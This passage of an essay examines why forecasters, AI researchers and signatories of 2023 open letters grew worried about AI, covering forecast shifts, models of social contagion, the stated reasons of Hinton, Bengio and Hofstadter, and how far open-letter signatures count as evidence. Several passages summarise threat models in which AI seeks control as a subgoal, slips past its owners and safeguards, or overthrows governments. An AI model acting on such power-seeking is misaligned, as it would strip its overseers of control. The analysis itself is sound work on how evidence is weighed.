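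The forecasters' record before 2022 is worse. They brought the easier forecast forward by 18 years in 2020 and had pushed it back by 15 by October 2021, although AI had not become less capable. One reader of Leong's post suggested that they had expected a successor to GPT-3 and were disappointed. Alexander could find no good reason for the reversal. The drop in 2022 has lasted longer. In 2026 the harder forecast was still close to its spring 2023 level, even though the press had turned to other subjects for long stretches. The easier forecast had moved 20 months later, perhaps because it has odd conditions, such as a limit on how many old exams the system may learn from.

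### Why the order of events is not enough

Publicity may also have affected the forecast in April 2022. Early that month Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people worry about AI, saying he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a newsletter published while the forecast was falling, points out that many Metaculus users who forecast AI read LessWrong, and raises the possibility of an information cascade. Yudkowsky's essay offered little new on dates, but readers found it far more upsetting than earlier ones. It appeared within weeks of PaLM and Chinchilla, so the effects of new evidence and publicity are almost as hard to separate as they are for GPT-4 and the pause letter.

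The number of people forecasting the easier question also grew, from 284 to 354 in the month to 12 April. If each person named one date, all 70 newcomers named early ones and nobody else changed their mind, the middle forecast would shift from the one that was 142nd from the earliest to the one that was about 107th. If those two forecasts were 2042 and 2036, newcomers alone would account for the whole six-year fall. That is quite possible, because forecasters disagreed by decades. By spring 2023 there were 747 forecasters, so most of those behind the 2026 forecast had not contributed to the 2042 one.

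Gato is a cleaner test. The easier question requires a system that can both converse and play a video game, and Gato did both. Between 21 April and 19 June, well after the essay's first impact, the forecast moved another three years nearer. If a general mood of alarm had caused that shift, it would not have been tied so closely to what the question required.

The date when someone changes their mind may also be misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee whom Alexander quotes, revisited his forecast in April and May 2022 after two years without updating it. He says striking events prompt people to think through arguments that were already available. A forecast that changes the day after a launch may therefore be based mostly on those older arguments.

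The timing is harder to explain by new evidence for AI researchers, who might be expected to respond to it early. In AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022, after PaLM and Gato, they gave almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence as in 2016. Their forecasts shortened only after ChatGPT. Alexander's account of their answers suggests why. They expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten a champion in 2019. They also expected five other abilities to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT displayed all five within months. Many of them evidently weren't following research outside their own specialities, so ChatGPT may have been the first evidence they looked at closely.

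The same goes for the public. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* argued that news about AI and cryptocurrency scams had long come with the same hype, and that only direct access let people tell which systems worked.

So forecasters moved first, and researchers and the public followed. Worry spreading from a small, alarmed community would produce the same order, but it should also have produced a gradual build-up of attention between April and November 2022. Pew's survey that December found public concern unchanged. The forecasters' change of mind did not spread far by word of mouth in those seven months, and it took a product launch to raise concern among researchers and the public.

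### Reading the shape of a surge

Crane and Sornette (2008) try to make that argument precise in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*. They begin with two sets of Google searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped when the disaster of December 2004 struck, then declined slowly. Searches for a Harry Potter film grew for weeks before its release, as fans talked to one another, and declined at much the same pace afterwards.

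In one model of surges in interest, people act some time after something prompts them, and each action can prompt other people to act. After the peak, interest falls in proportion to 1/*t*ᵖ, where *t* is the time since the peak. The exponent *p* depends on what caused the surge and how readily people pass their interest on.

| Cause of the surge | Exponent *p* | Build-up before the peak | Interest on day 10, as a share of day 1 |
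|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | 1.4 | Very little | 4% |
| Outside event, much sharing | 0.6 | Very little | 25% |
| Sharing alone | 0.2 | Substantial | 63% |

Crane and Sornette tested the model on nearly 5 million YouTube videos. About 500,000 had a burst of views, and their rates of decline clustered around these three exponents. Videos with the slowest decline also had the most growth before the peak, as the model predicts.

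Attention to AI was flat until ChatGPT's release and jumped immediately afterward, the pattern expected from an outside event. Nobody can measure how attention would have declined from there, because Microsoft's chatbot, GPT-4 and the open letters kept setting off new surges. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* makes the more general point that inside and outside causes are usually closely entangled. An outside event also need not contain any evidence. A letter from a film star who had never used a chatbot could cause the same sudden jump in attention as a new model.

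Crane and Sornette use a kind of model called a *Hawkes process*, which can be used to calculate how much copying follows a single event. The rate of new events at any moment is a background rate, caused from outside, plus a gradually fading contribution from each past event. The *branching ratio* is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. If the ratio is 0.8, one press release leads to an average of 0.8 follow-up articles, which lead to 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, of which four are responses to other coverage.

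A sixfold rise in articles could therefore have two causes. There might have been six times as many newsworthy events, with journalists copying one another no more than before. Or the number of events might have stayed the same while the branching ratio rose from 0.4 to 0.9, which raises the total for each event from 1.7 articles to 10. Both would produce the same monthly counts. Exact publication times would help distinguish them, but a statistician who left out some outside events would overestimate the copying. For example, a model that includes Microsoft's chatbot launch in February but not OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March may count the March articles as copies of February's.

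The economist Peyton Young proposed another test in 2009, based on how quickly a new practice spreads. Under *contagion*, people adopt it after meeting someone who has. Under *conformity*, they wait until enough others have adopted it, and under *social learning*, until they have seen enough of how it worked out for others. Suppose that each month contagion adds half the product of the adopting and non-adopting shares of the population. When 10 per cent have adopted, another 4.5 per cent join that month, so the number of adopters grows by 45 per cent. When half have adopted, it grows by only 25 per cent. Under contagion this growth rate can only fall, but under conformity or social learning it can rise for a while, so an early rise would count against simple contagion.

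Applying this to worry about AI would require a survey that asked the same question often during the rise. Pew asked its question in December 2022 and next in August 2023, and almost any pattern of change between those dates would fit the two results.

### Why influence is so hard to measure

Information about groups doesn't solve the problem. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski examined whether an observer can tell how much people's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. The answer is generally no without strong assumptions, as *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) recounts. This is called the *reflection problem*, because the average reflects the behaviour of the same people it is supposed to influence.

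Suppose each researcher in a laboratory has a level of concern equal to what the evidence alone would produce, plus some fraction of the laboratory's average, which is 10. The evidence might account for all 10, with nobody influencing anybody. It might instead account for 5, with each person adding half the average, or for 2, with each adding four-fifths. All three cases give an average of 10, so we can't tell from the average which is right.

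Shalizi and Thomas proved that even knowing who is friends with whom does not let an observer identify contagion if friends resemble each other in ways nobody has recorded. The observer can see that one person's change of mind followed another's, but not whether the other person caused it. In their example, Ian and Joey both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends on roller coasters because both love thrills. They may also both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

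In the proof, Joey's earlier behaviour is a clue to his hidden character. Because friends tend to be alike, his character is a clue to Ian's, which helps predict what Ian does next. Joey's past therefore predicts Ian's future even if neither friend influences the other. This remains true after accounting for Ian's own past, and adding a third friend doesn't change it.

In an invented example of an open letter, half of all researchers find the recent results alarming. Of these, 60 per cent sign, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Researchers choose a close colleague who shares their view of the results 80 per cent of the time, and nobody influences anyone else. A researcher whose colleague signed then has a 46 per cent chance of signing too, compared with 29 per cent for one whose colleague did not. An outsider could easily mistake that 17-point gap for peer pressure.

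Friends also share surroundings, a separate problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. If OpenAI gave one laboratory early access to GPT-4, its members might all become worried in the same week because they had tried the model.

Comparing dates is especially hard for 2023 because GPT-4, the pause letter and a *Time* article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down all came out within about two weeks. Someone who became worried on 30 March could have been responding to any of the three. Even daily data would not reliably separate their effects, because people take days to try a model or think an argument through.

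### Records that could separate the causes

Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can measure influence if they can record every trait that affects either people's behaviour or their choice of friends, which is difficult. They discuss a study of instant-messaging users that accounted for 46 characteristics and could still have missed something. Another approach they describe compares a friend who could have influenced someone with a similar person who could not. For the pause letter, that might mean comparing colleagues who signed before a researcher did with equally close colleagues who signed later. If the early signers predict the researcher's decision no better than the late ones, similarity is the likelier explanation.

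Ideally the records would show when each person first used a capable model, when they first saw the letter or the coverage, and their private estimates of the risk before and after each. A tester who used GPT-4 in September 2022 and raised their estimate in October could not have been copying a letter published the following March. If a researcher had used GPT-4 for months without concern, then raised their estimate the day after a respected colleague signed, the signature probably influenced them.

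Metaculus already has some of this information because it dates each user's forecasts. It could check whether the 284 people who were forecasting before the rush of newcomers changed their predicted dates in April 2022, and whether they did so before or after Yudkowsky's essay. A commenter on Leong's post asked for much the same comparison while the forecast was still falling. This comparison would show how much of the drop came from newcomers, but it would cover only timelines and only people keen enough to forecast them.

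OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023, after an order from the country's data-protection authority, while Italian newspapers went on covering AI. A pollster who had asked Italians and Spaniards the same questions before and after the block could have compared Spaniards, who had both ChatGPT and the news coverage, with Italians, who had mainly the coverage. The comparison would have been rough, because Italians had already had four months to try ChatGPT and the ban was itself front-page news.

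## Examine the reasons given by people who changed their minds

Hardly anyone kept records that would separate these causes, but several well-known researchers who became worried in 2023 explained why in interviews and essays. An explanation is most useful when it includes an observation that surprised the person, because an outsider can check it and decide how much it should count. An outsider can check much less when the reason is "everyone I respect is worried."

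### Six questions to ask

1. What did the person believe before? A statement from the time is better than a memory, because people often misremember their old opinions.
2. What did they observe? Others can check that a model explained a joke, but "progress has been astonishing" is too vague to check.
3. When did they observe it? Something they saw after changing their mind can't have been the cause.
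4. Does the observation bear on the claim? A high exam score is evidence of ability, but weak evidence about whether people could control the machine.
5. Do they cite other people's opinions? An outsider can judge a borrowed argument on its merits, but should not count a borrowed opinion twice.
6. What did the change cost them? A scientist who disowns part of their life's work is probably sincere, though sincere people can be wrong, and fame may make up for some of the cost.

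### Hinton and the joke

Hinton had long worried about how people might use AI, especially in weapons, but not about AI itself. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human existence, and that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought brains were better than artificial networks. He said he changed his mind because Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked him.

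Google published its PaLM paper in April 2022, and Hinton worked at Google, so he could have seen PaLM's abilities well before ChatGPT came out. But he did not say when he saw them, and he went public only in May 2023. By then he was also citing GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4 far exceeded any person in general knowledge and could already do simple reasoning. PaLM may have changed his mind in 2022, or ChatGPT may have led him to reconsider what PaLM had done.

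Hinton argued that machines would overtake people because copies of a network can share what they learn. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the same network, give each one different material to learn from and combine the results, so that every copy gains what any of them has learned. People have to pass on what they know through language, which is slow. Hinton gives the example of teaching someone quantum mechanics in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

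Engineers had been able to copy networks for decades, so the argument was as true in 2013 as in 2023. But a thousand copies of a program that can barely recognise a cat threaten no one, and by 2023 the networks had learned much more.

Whether AI will become more intelligent than people is also a separate question from whether it will be dangerous. UNB's fuller quotation of Hinton shows that he suddenly switched his views on "whether these things are going to be more intelligent than us". His argument that they will be dangerous also depends on people letting AI systems set their own subgoals, which he expects because it makes the systems more efficient. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so he thinks the systems will tend to seek it. He compared this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up.

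Philosophers and computer scientists had published versions of this argument years earlier, and neither PaLM's joke nor GPT-4's general knowledge tests it. Hinton himself says in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that people may be able to keep smarter machines benevolent, "but maybe not".

When Lazarus pressed him for a probability, Hinton said that someone who has two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50 per cent. That number reflects ignorance, and it depends on how one divides the possibilities. With three outcomes (extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither), the same rule would lower the chance of extinction to a third.

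Hinton also heard other people's worries. He told Lazarus that he regularly talked to Ilya Sutskever, a former student who was then OpenAI's chief scientist and was "quite concerned". Hinton's resignation is weaker evidence of conviction than it might seem, because he had more than one reason to leave Google. UNB reported that he left specifically to share his concerns, but he told Lazarus that he was also finding technical work harder at 75 and thought people would find his praise of Google more credible if he no longer worked there.

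### Bengio's account

Bengio gave the fullest explanation. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in August 2023, that he had understood the argument but set it aside because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

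When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. This counted against his published view that such reasoning would need ingredients that were still missing. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap, which gave him evidence that most outsiders lacked. He now gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

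All of this is evidence about timelines. Bengio took much of the argument for danger from other people. He had known Russell's argument for four years, and the shorter timeline removed his reason for ignoring it. He also credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge on the advantages of digital hardware. Bengio notes that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that speed, dictating a model of 500 billion 16-bit numbers would take about 6,500 years, while a link carrying 10 billion bits per second could copy it in 13 minutes.

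Bengio signed the pause letter in March, so Hinton's talk in May can't explain why he signed. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes simple copying less likely, but they had worked in the same field for decades and were reacting to the same few models. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that experts would find the models impressive than that the two men were right about what would follow.

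The order of Bengio's account also matters. He signed largely because of worries about misuse, such as someone cheaply retraining a harmless model to do harm, though he also mentions loss of control. He describes only later how he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Emotion played a large part in Bengio's change of mind. He writes that his 20-month-old grandchild was often in his thoughts, and that before 2023 he had been "somehow looking the other way". Having a grandchild is no evidence about what AI will do, and it could have made a remote danger feel more likely. But he also thinks that researchers' pride in their work leads them to dismiss such dangers, so the new feeling may have offset an old bias. He acknowledges that his thinking is probably still biased, but readers can't tell from this in which direction to correct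 for it.

### Hofstadter's reversal

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a prominent sceptic of language models. He wrote in *The Economist* in June 2022 that GPT-3 had given a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. A year later he told Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now thought they might soon far surpass it. The idea terrified him, and he thought about it almost every day.

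He named the achievements that had gradually weakened his old view, including victories at chess and Go, better translation and even poetry. He was also surprised that networks in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything resembling deep thought, which contradicted a specific expectation of his. But some of these systems had given him pause about 20 years earlier, so his change of mind was less sudden than "reversal" suggests.

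His fear also predated 2023. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his, recalls in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* that he told about 20 Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified". He feared then that machines would match human creativity by shallow means, which would show that people were less profound than he had believed. Much of his distress in 2023 was similar. He said AI made him feel inferior, and that people might come to matter as little as cockroaches. He was unsure whether machines would destroy humanity, but called it "certainly conceivable".

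So Hofstadter's account is good evidence that the new systems surprised a knowledgeable sceptic, who gave up a cherished belief though this was painful for him. It adds little evidence about extinction, because he gives no argument for why the machines would turn on people. He also saw the systems' faults, so he was not simply swept up in enthusiasm for them. He told Kim about a nonsensical proof by ChatGPT, and The Decoder (2023) quotes his warning that treating such systems as reliable authorities would be a "deep mistake".

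Hinton, Hofstadter and Bengio gave similar estimates of when machines might become smarter than people. Hinton told Lazarus "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", Hofstadter wavered between five and 20, and Bengio said five to 20. This looks like copying, and Hofstadter did mention an interview with Hinton, but five and 20 are also natural numbers to choose for something that seems close and is hard to date.

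### People who saw the same systems and did not move

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that models trained on text understand little about the physical world and can't plan well, so human-level AI would need a different design. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, and that engineers don't have to build it into machines.

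Hinton argues that a machine with no desire for power in itself could still seek it as a subgoal, a means to some other goal. LeCun replies that engineers could give machines objectives and limits that prevent this. The main question is whether they could do so reliably, which nobody could find out by using ChatGPT.

Mitchell doubted that a high test score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. In a study she published with two colleagues in late 2023, people solved about nine in ten simple pattern puzzles, and GPT-4 solved about a third. She also found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions. Researchers who fear a loss of control answer that a machine might understand perfectly and still pursue a different goal.

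The economist Robin Hanson had debated AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2008 and seen earlier waves of excitement about AI pass. In his March 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, he argued that the feared catastrophe requires many things to happen together. For instance, one system would have to improve itself far beyond its rivals without its owners stopping it, and develop goals hostile to people. A more fluent chatbot makes few of these steps more likely, so someone who found the combination improbable in 2022 had little reason to change their mind in 2023.

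AI has since made so much progress in mathematics that doubts about whether such systems could reason now look much too strong. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up somewhat better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by 2027. The arguments about danger are harder to judge by results like these.

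*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) points out that dangerous capabilities by 2030 and extinction by 2030 are different predictions. For the first to lead to the second, someone has to deploy the system, it has to defeat the safeguards, and the result has to kill everyone. Hinton and LeCun could agree completely about what GPT-4 can do and still disagree widely about those steps.

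### Why stated reasons can mislead

People are often wrong about why they think what they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the rightmost pair and 12 per cent the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

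In the same way, a researcher could sincerely say that a joke changed their mind when a month of lunches with worried colleagues had influenced them more. So when someone gives only technical reasons, an outsider can't conclude that nobody influenced them. People do occasionally notice the influence. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, one participant says their timelines had been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". They expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to take decades after talking to some friends, but less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.

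The press also chooses which changes of mind the public hears about. Allyn (2023) reported that the rapper Snoop Dogg had been discussing Hinton's warning at a conference in Beverly Hills. LeCun's unchanged opinion was less newsworthy. The headline of a November 2026 article, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), was again a convert's admission. Headline writers can also attribute statements to converts that they never made. In May 2023 the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone in the media.

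Suppose 100 eminent researchers try a new model. Six become more worried, six become less worried and 88 don't change their minds. If newspapers interview five of the first six and one of the others, readers will think the profession is alarmed, although on balance its opinion hasn't changed. With thousands of AI researchers, a few striking changes of mind were likely in 2023 whether or not the evidence was strong. They are therefore more useful as a source of arguments to check than as a measure of expert opinion.

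### Forecasters who put their old numbers on record

Some later forecasters left a clearer record of why they changed their minds. In January 2026 Cotra, who had by then moved to the evaluation organisation METR, published a forecast whose middle estimate was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours when she wrote. By March the estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, while noting that the new figure could be anything from 5 to 66 hours.

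An outsider learns nothing from a forecaster's growing alarm if the forecaster would have become more alarmed whatever happened, so it also helps to check whether they ever report disappointing evidence. Greenblatt (2025) does in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that AI might be completing eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and reported that progress had been faster than usual but without any very large jump.

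The clearest case is from November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, had published its expectations several times that year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR, after three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

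Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. If a model of faster progress would have put the chance at 40 per cent, the result favours that model over that forecast by more than 10 to 1. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029.

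Here the old belief, the observation and the date are all on record, unlike in the case of Hinton's joke. But METR's estimate is uncertain (it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and many people revised their forecasts because of the same report. One of them is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he cites METR as well as AI's progress on problems with checkable answers, and adds that he had been debating the question with other people for months. An outsider should treat METR's report as one piece of evidence, however many forecasters cite it.

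Some of the people who changed their minds may also have been reacting late to information that was already available. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that attentive people should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He thought the changes were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. The economist Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he objected that the findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show that automated research would lead to machines better than experts at everything else.

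People who had used the same systems did not agree either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. In late November, after both had read the same report, Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50.

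The safety researcher Paul Christiano made a change of mind easier to assess by giving separate estimates for timing and danger. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers proceeded as fast as they could. METR's measurements are relevant to the first estimate, but checking the second requires looking at how well people can control such systems.

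## Count the independent judgements behind an open letter

When a scientist explains a change of mind, an outsider can follow the reasoning step by step, but an open letter is mostly a list of names. News reports tend to lead with the number of signatories. The list would look the same whether 350 experts reached the conclusion separately or one persuaded the other 349. Some signatories may not even agree with the text.

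### The two documents of 2023

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute described companies as being in an "out-of-control race" and warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. Besides the six-month pause, it called for new regulators, ways of marking AI-generated material, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. People could therefore have signed because they were worried about fake news, unemployment or extinction.

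The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Everyone else learned of the letter when asked to sign. Bengio advised on the text and was also an early signatory, so his signature is not an independent check of its content.

The institute privately approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. After the letter leaked early and pranksters added false names, the institute tightened its checks. By 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Later signatories used a form on the same page as the list of names. The public total passed 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because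 it has removed names it could not verify.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at one in two.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. More than 350 people had signed by the time Roose reported the statement, so they decided before the headlines appeared, though the organisers may have told them who else had agreed. People who signed later could see Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list.

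People can read even such a short text differently, which makes a signature under it hard to interpret. Two days after the statement was published, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he would put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had paid more attention to that comparison than to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

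### Why experts signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

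Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". He valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Another signatory had not read all of it. Others worried about voice-cloning fraud, misinformation, job losses or people growing attached to chatbots, and one said that civil engineers, unlike AI developers, don't build a new kind of bridge and just let the public try it. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

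Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed partly because, "given the main signatories", it could have an effect on the public. The famous signatories changed his opinion of how much publicity the letter would get, but apparently not his opinion of AI. His signature was therefore not part of an information cascade, in which people take earlier choices as evidence.

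The sample is small and consists only of people who signed. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and signatories who wanted to distance themselves from talk of extinction may have been especially keen to reply. The interviews therefore can't show what share of all signatories feared extinction, but they do show that it would be a mistake to count every signature as an expression of that fear.

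The signatures are better evidence for the milder claim that companies were developing AI too fast. Everyone who replied accepted some version of it, but for different reasons. Someone who signed out of concern about fraud would have no reason to withdraw if the worry about jobs turned out to be unfounded. Many of the same signatures provide almost no evidence about extinction.

### When a second signature adds evidence

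Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much evidence a second person's agreement adds to the first person's opinion. In 2001 Alvin Goldman considered a non-expert who has to choose between rival experts and is tempted to side with the larger group. He argued that if a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion.

His proof uses likelihood ratios. Suppose that Ruth, an AI researcher, has an 80 per cent chance of signing a warning if the danger is serious and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, so her signature has a likelihood ratio of 4. Her student Sam then signs. Sam's signature strengthens the evidence only if he is more likely to follow Ruth when she is right than when she is wrong.

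| How Sam decides | Chance that he signs after Ruth if she is right | Chance that he signs after Ruth if she is wrong | Ratio for Sam's signature | Ratio for both signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies Ruth | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Copies Ruth when he has time | 60% | 60% | 1 | 4 |
| Checks Ruth's argument before signing | 90% | 45% | 2 | 8 |
| Judges separately, as well as Ruth does | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

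The second row shows the less obvious part of Goldman's result. Sam often doesn't sign, so he isn't slavishly following Ruth, but his reasons for not signing have nothing to do with whether she is right.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to hesitate is that people usually choose whom to follow. If Sam came to work with Ruth because her earlier predictions had been good, a stranger can take his loyalty as some evidence of her reliability, even if Sam never checks her work again.

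Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who rely on someone else's word often keep using their own judgement. They watch for mistakes and would give up the belief if they found one. This puts Sam in the third row, where his signature doubles the strength of the evidence. Goldman had allowed for such followers, so he and Lackey disagree partly about how common they are. A signatory of the pause letter who had spent a week testing GPT-4 probably belongs in the third row, while the one who hadn't read the whole text probably doesn't.

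It is often impossible to find out who influenced whom. *Belief dependence* (2019) proposes testing instead whether an outsider should have expected two people to agree before learning what either of them thought. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one person's belief would be. Hinton and Bengio had worked in the same field for decades, so some agreement was to be expected even if they never discussed the matter. But LeCun had much the same background and came to the opposite view, so Hinton and Bengio's agreement was not certain in advance, and Bengio's signature adds something to Hinton's.

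Lahno (2014) showed in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that even when equally competent experts judge separately, their majority view can be a poor guide if they all rely on the same source of evidence. He points out that the usual argument for trusting majorities assumes that an expert is as reliable when saying yes as when saying no.

A call for caution may well break that assumption, since many people would sign it just in case. Suppose a hundred researchers have seen the same test results. Each has a 90 per cent chance of signing if the results are alarming and a 40 per cent chance if they are reassuring. Sixty of them sign. Although that is a majority, it is a far more likely outcome if the results were reassuring than if they were alarming. An outsider would need to know that the other forty declined to work this out, but an open letter lists only the people who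 signed.

### A formula for the effective number

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* complains that both sides in a similar dispute had argued about numbers without estimating how much harm dependence does. Statisticians have a simple formula that gives a rough estimate. The *effective number of judgements* is the number of independent opinions that would carry the same information as a larger group of correlated ones:

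effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. When *r* is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error.

The formula comes from working out how far the average of many estimates is likely to be from the truth. Let *v* be the variance of one person's error, which is the average squared error if people are right on average. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *v*/*n*. When errors are correlated, each one overlaps with the *n* − 1 others, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate.

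If the judgements of the extinction statement's 350 signatories have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent judgements is 350 / (1 + 349 × 0.1) = 9.7, or about ten. The table gives the effective number for other cases, including the pause letter's 31,810 signatures.

| People | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
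| 350 | 78 | 19 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 31,810 | 99.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

A crowd of any size provides at most as much evidence as 1/*r* independent judgements, so with a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten. Once a few hundred people have signed, tens of thousands more add almost no evidence. A campaigner who wanted stronger evidence would do better to find a few people whose mistakes are unlikely to resemble those of the existing signatories, such as engineers from another field or researchers who have never read the standard books on AI risk.

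The formula assumes that everyone is about equally accurate and that the outsider gives everyone equal weight. It also works best for numerical estimates. A signature carries less information than a percentage, so ten independent signatures are worth less than ten independent estimates.

A more serious problem is that the formula is meant for a group chosen without regard to its members' opinions, but the organisers of an open letter look for people who agree with them. If they could find 350 supporters whether or not the danger was real, the signatures would be no evidence of danger, even with a correlation of 0.

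Dependence does not always make a group less informative, and *The problem of dependency* questions the standard view that it simply means redundancy. In the formula, a negative correlation raises the effective number of independent judgements. If one forecaster tends to be too gloomy when another is too cheerful, and their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the two are worth four independent forecasters.

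### How one might estimate *r*

The correlation *r* cannot be estimated from the signatories' agreement, because people who are all right also agree. It measures how their errors are correlated, so estimating it requires questions whose answers later become known.

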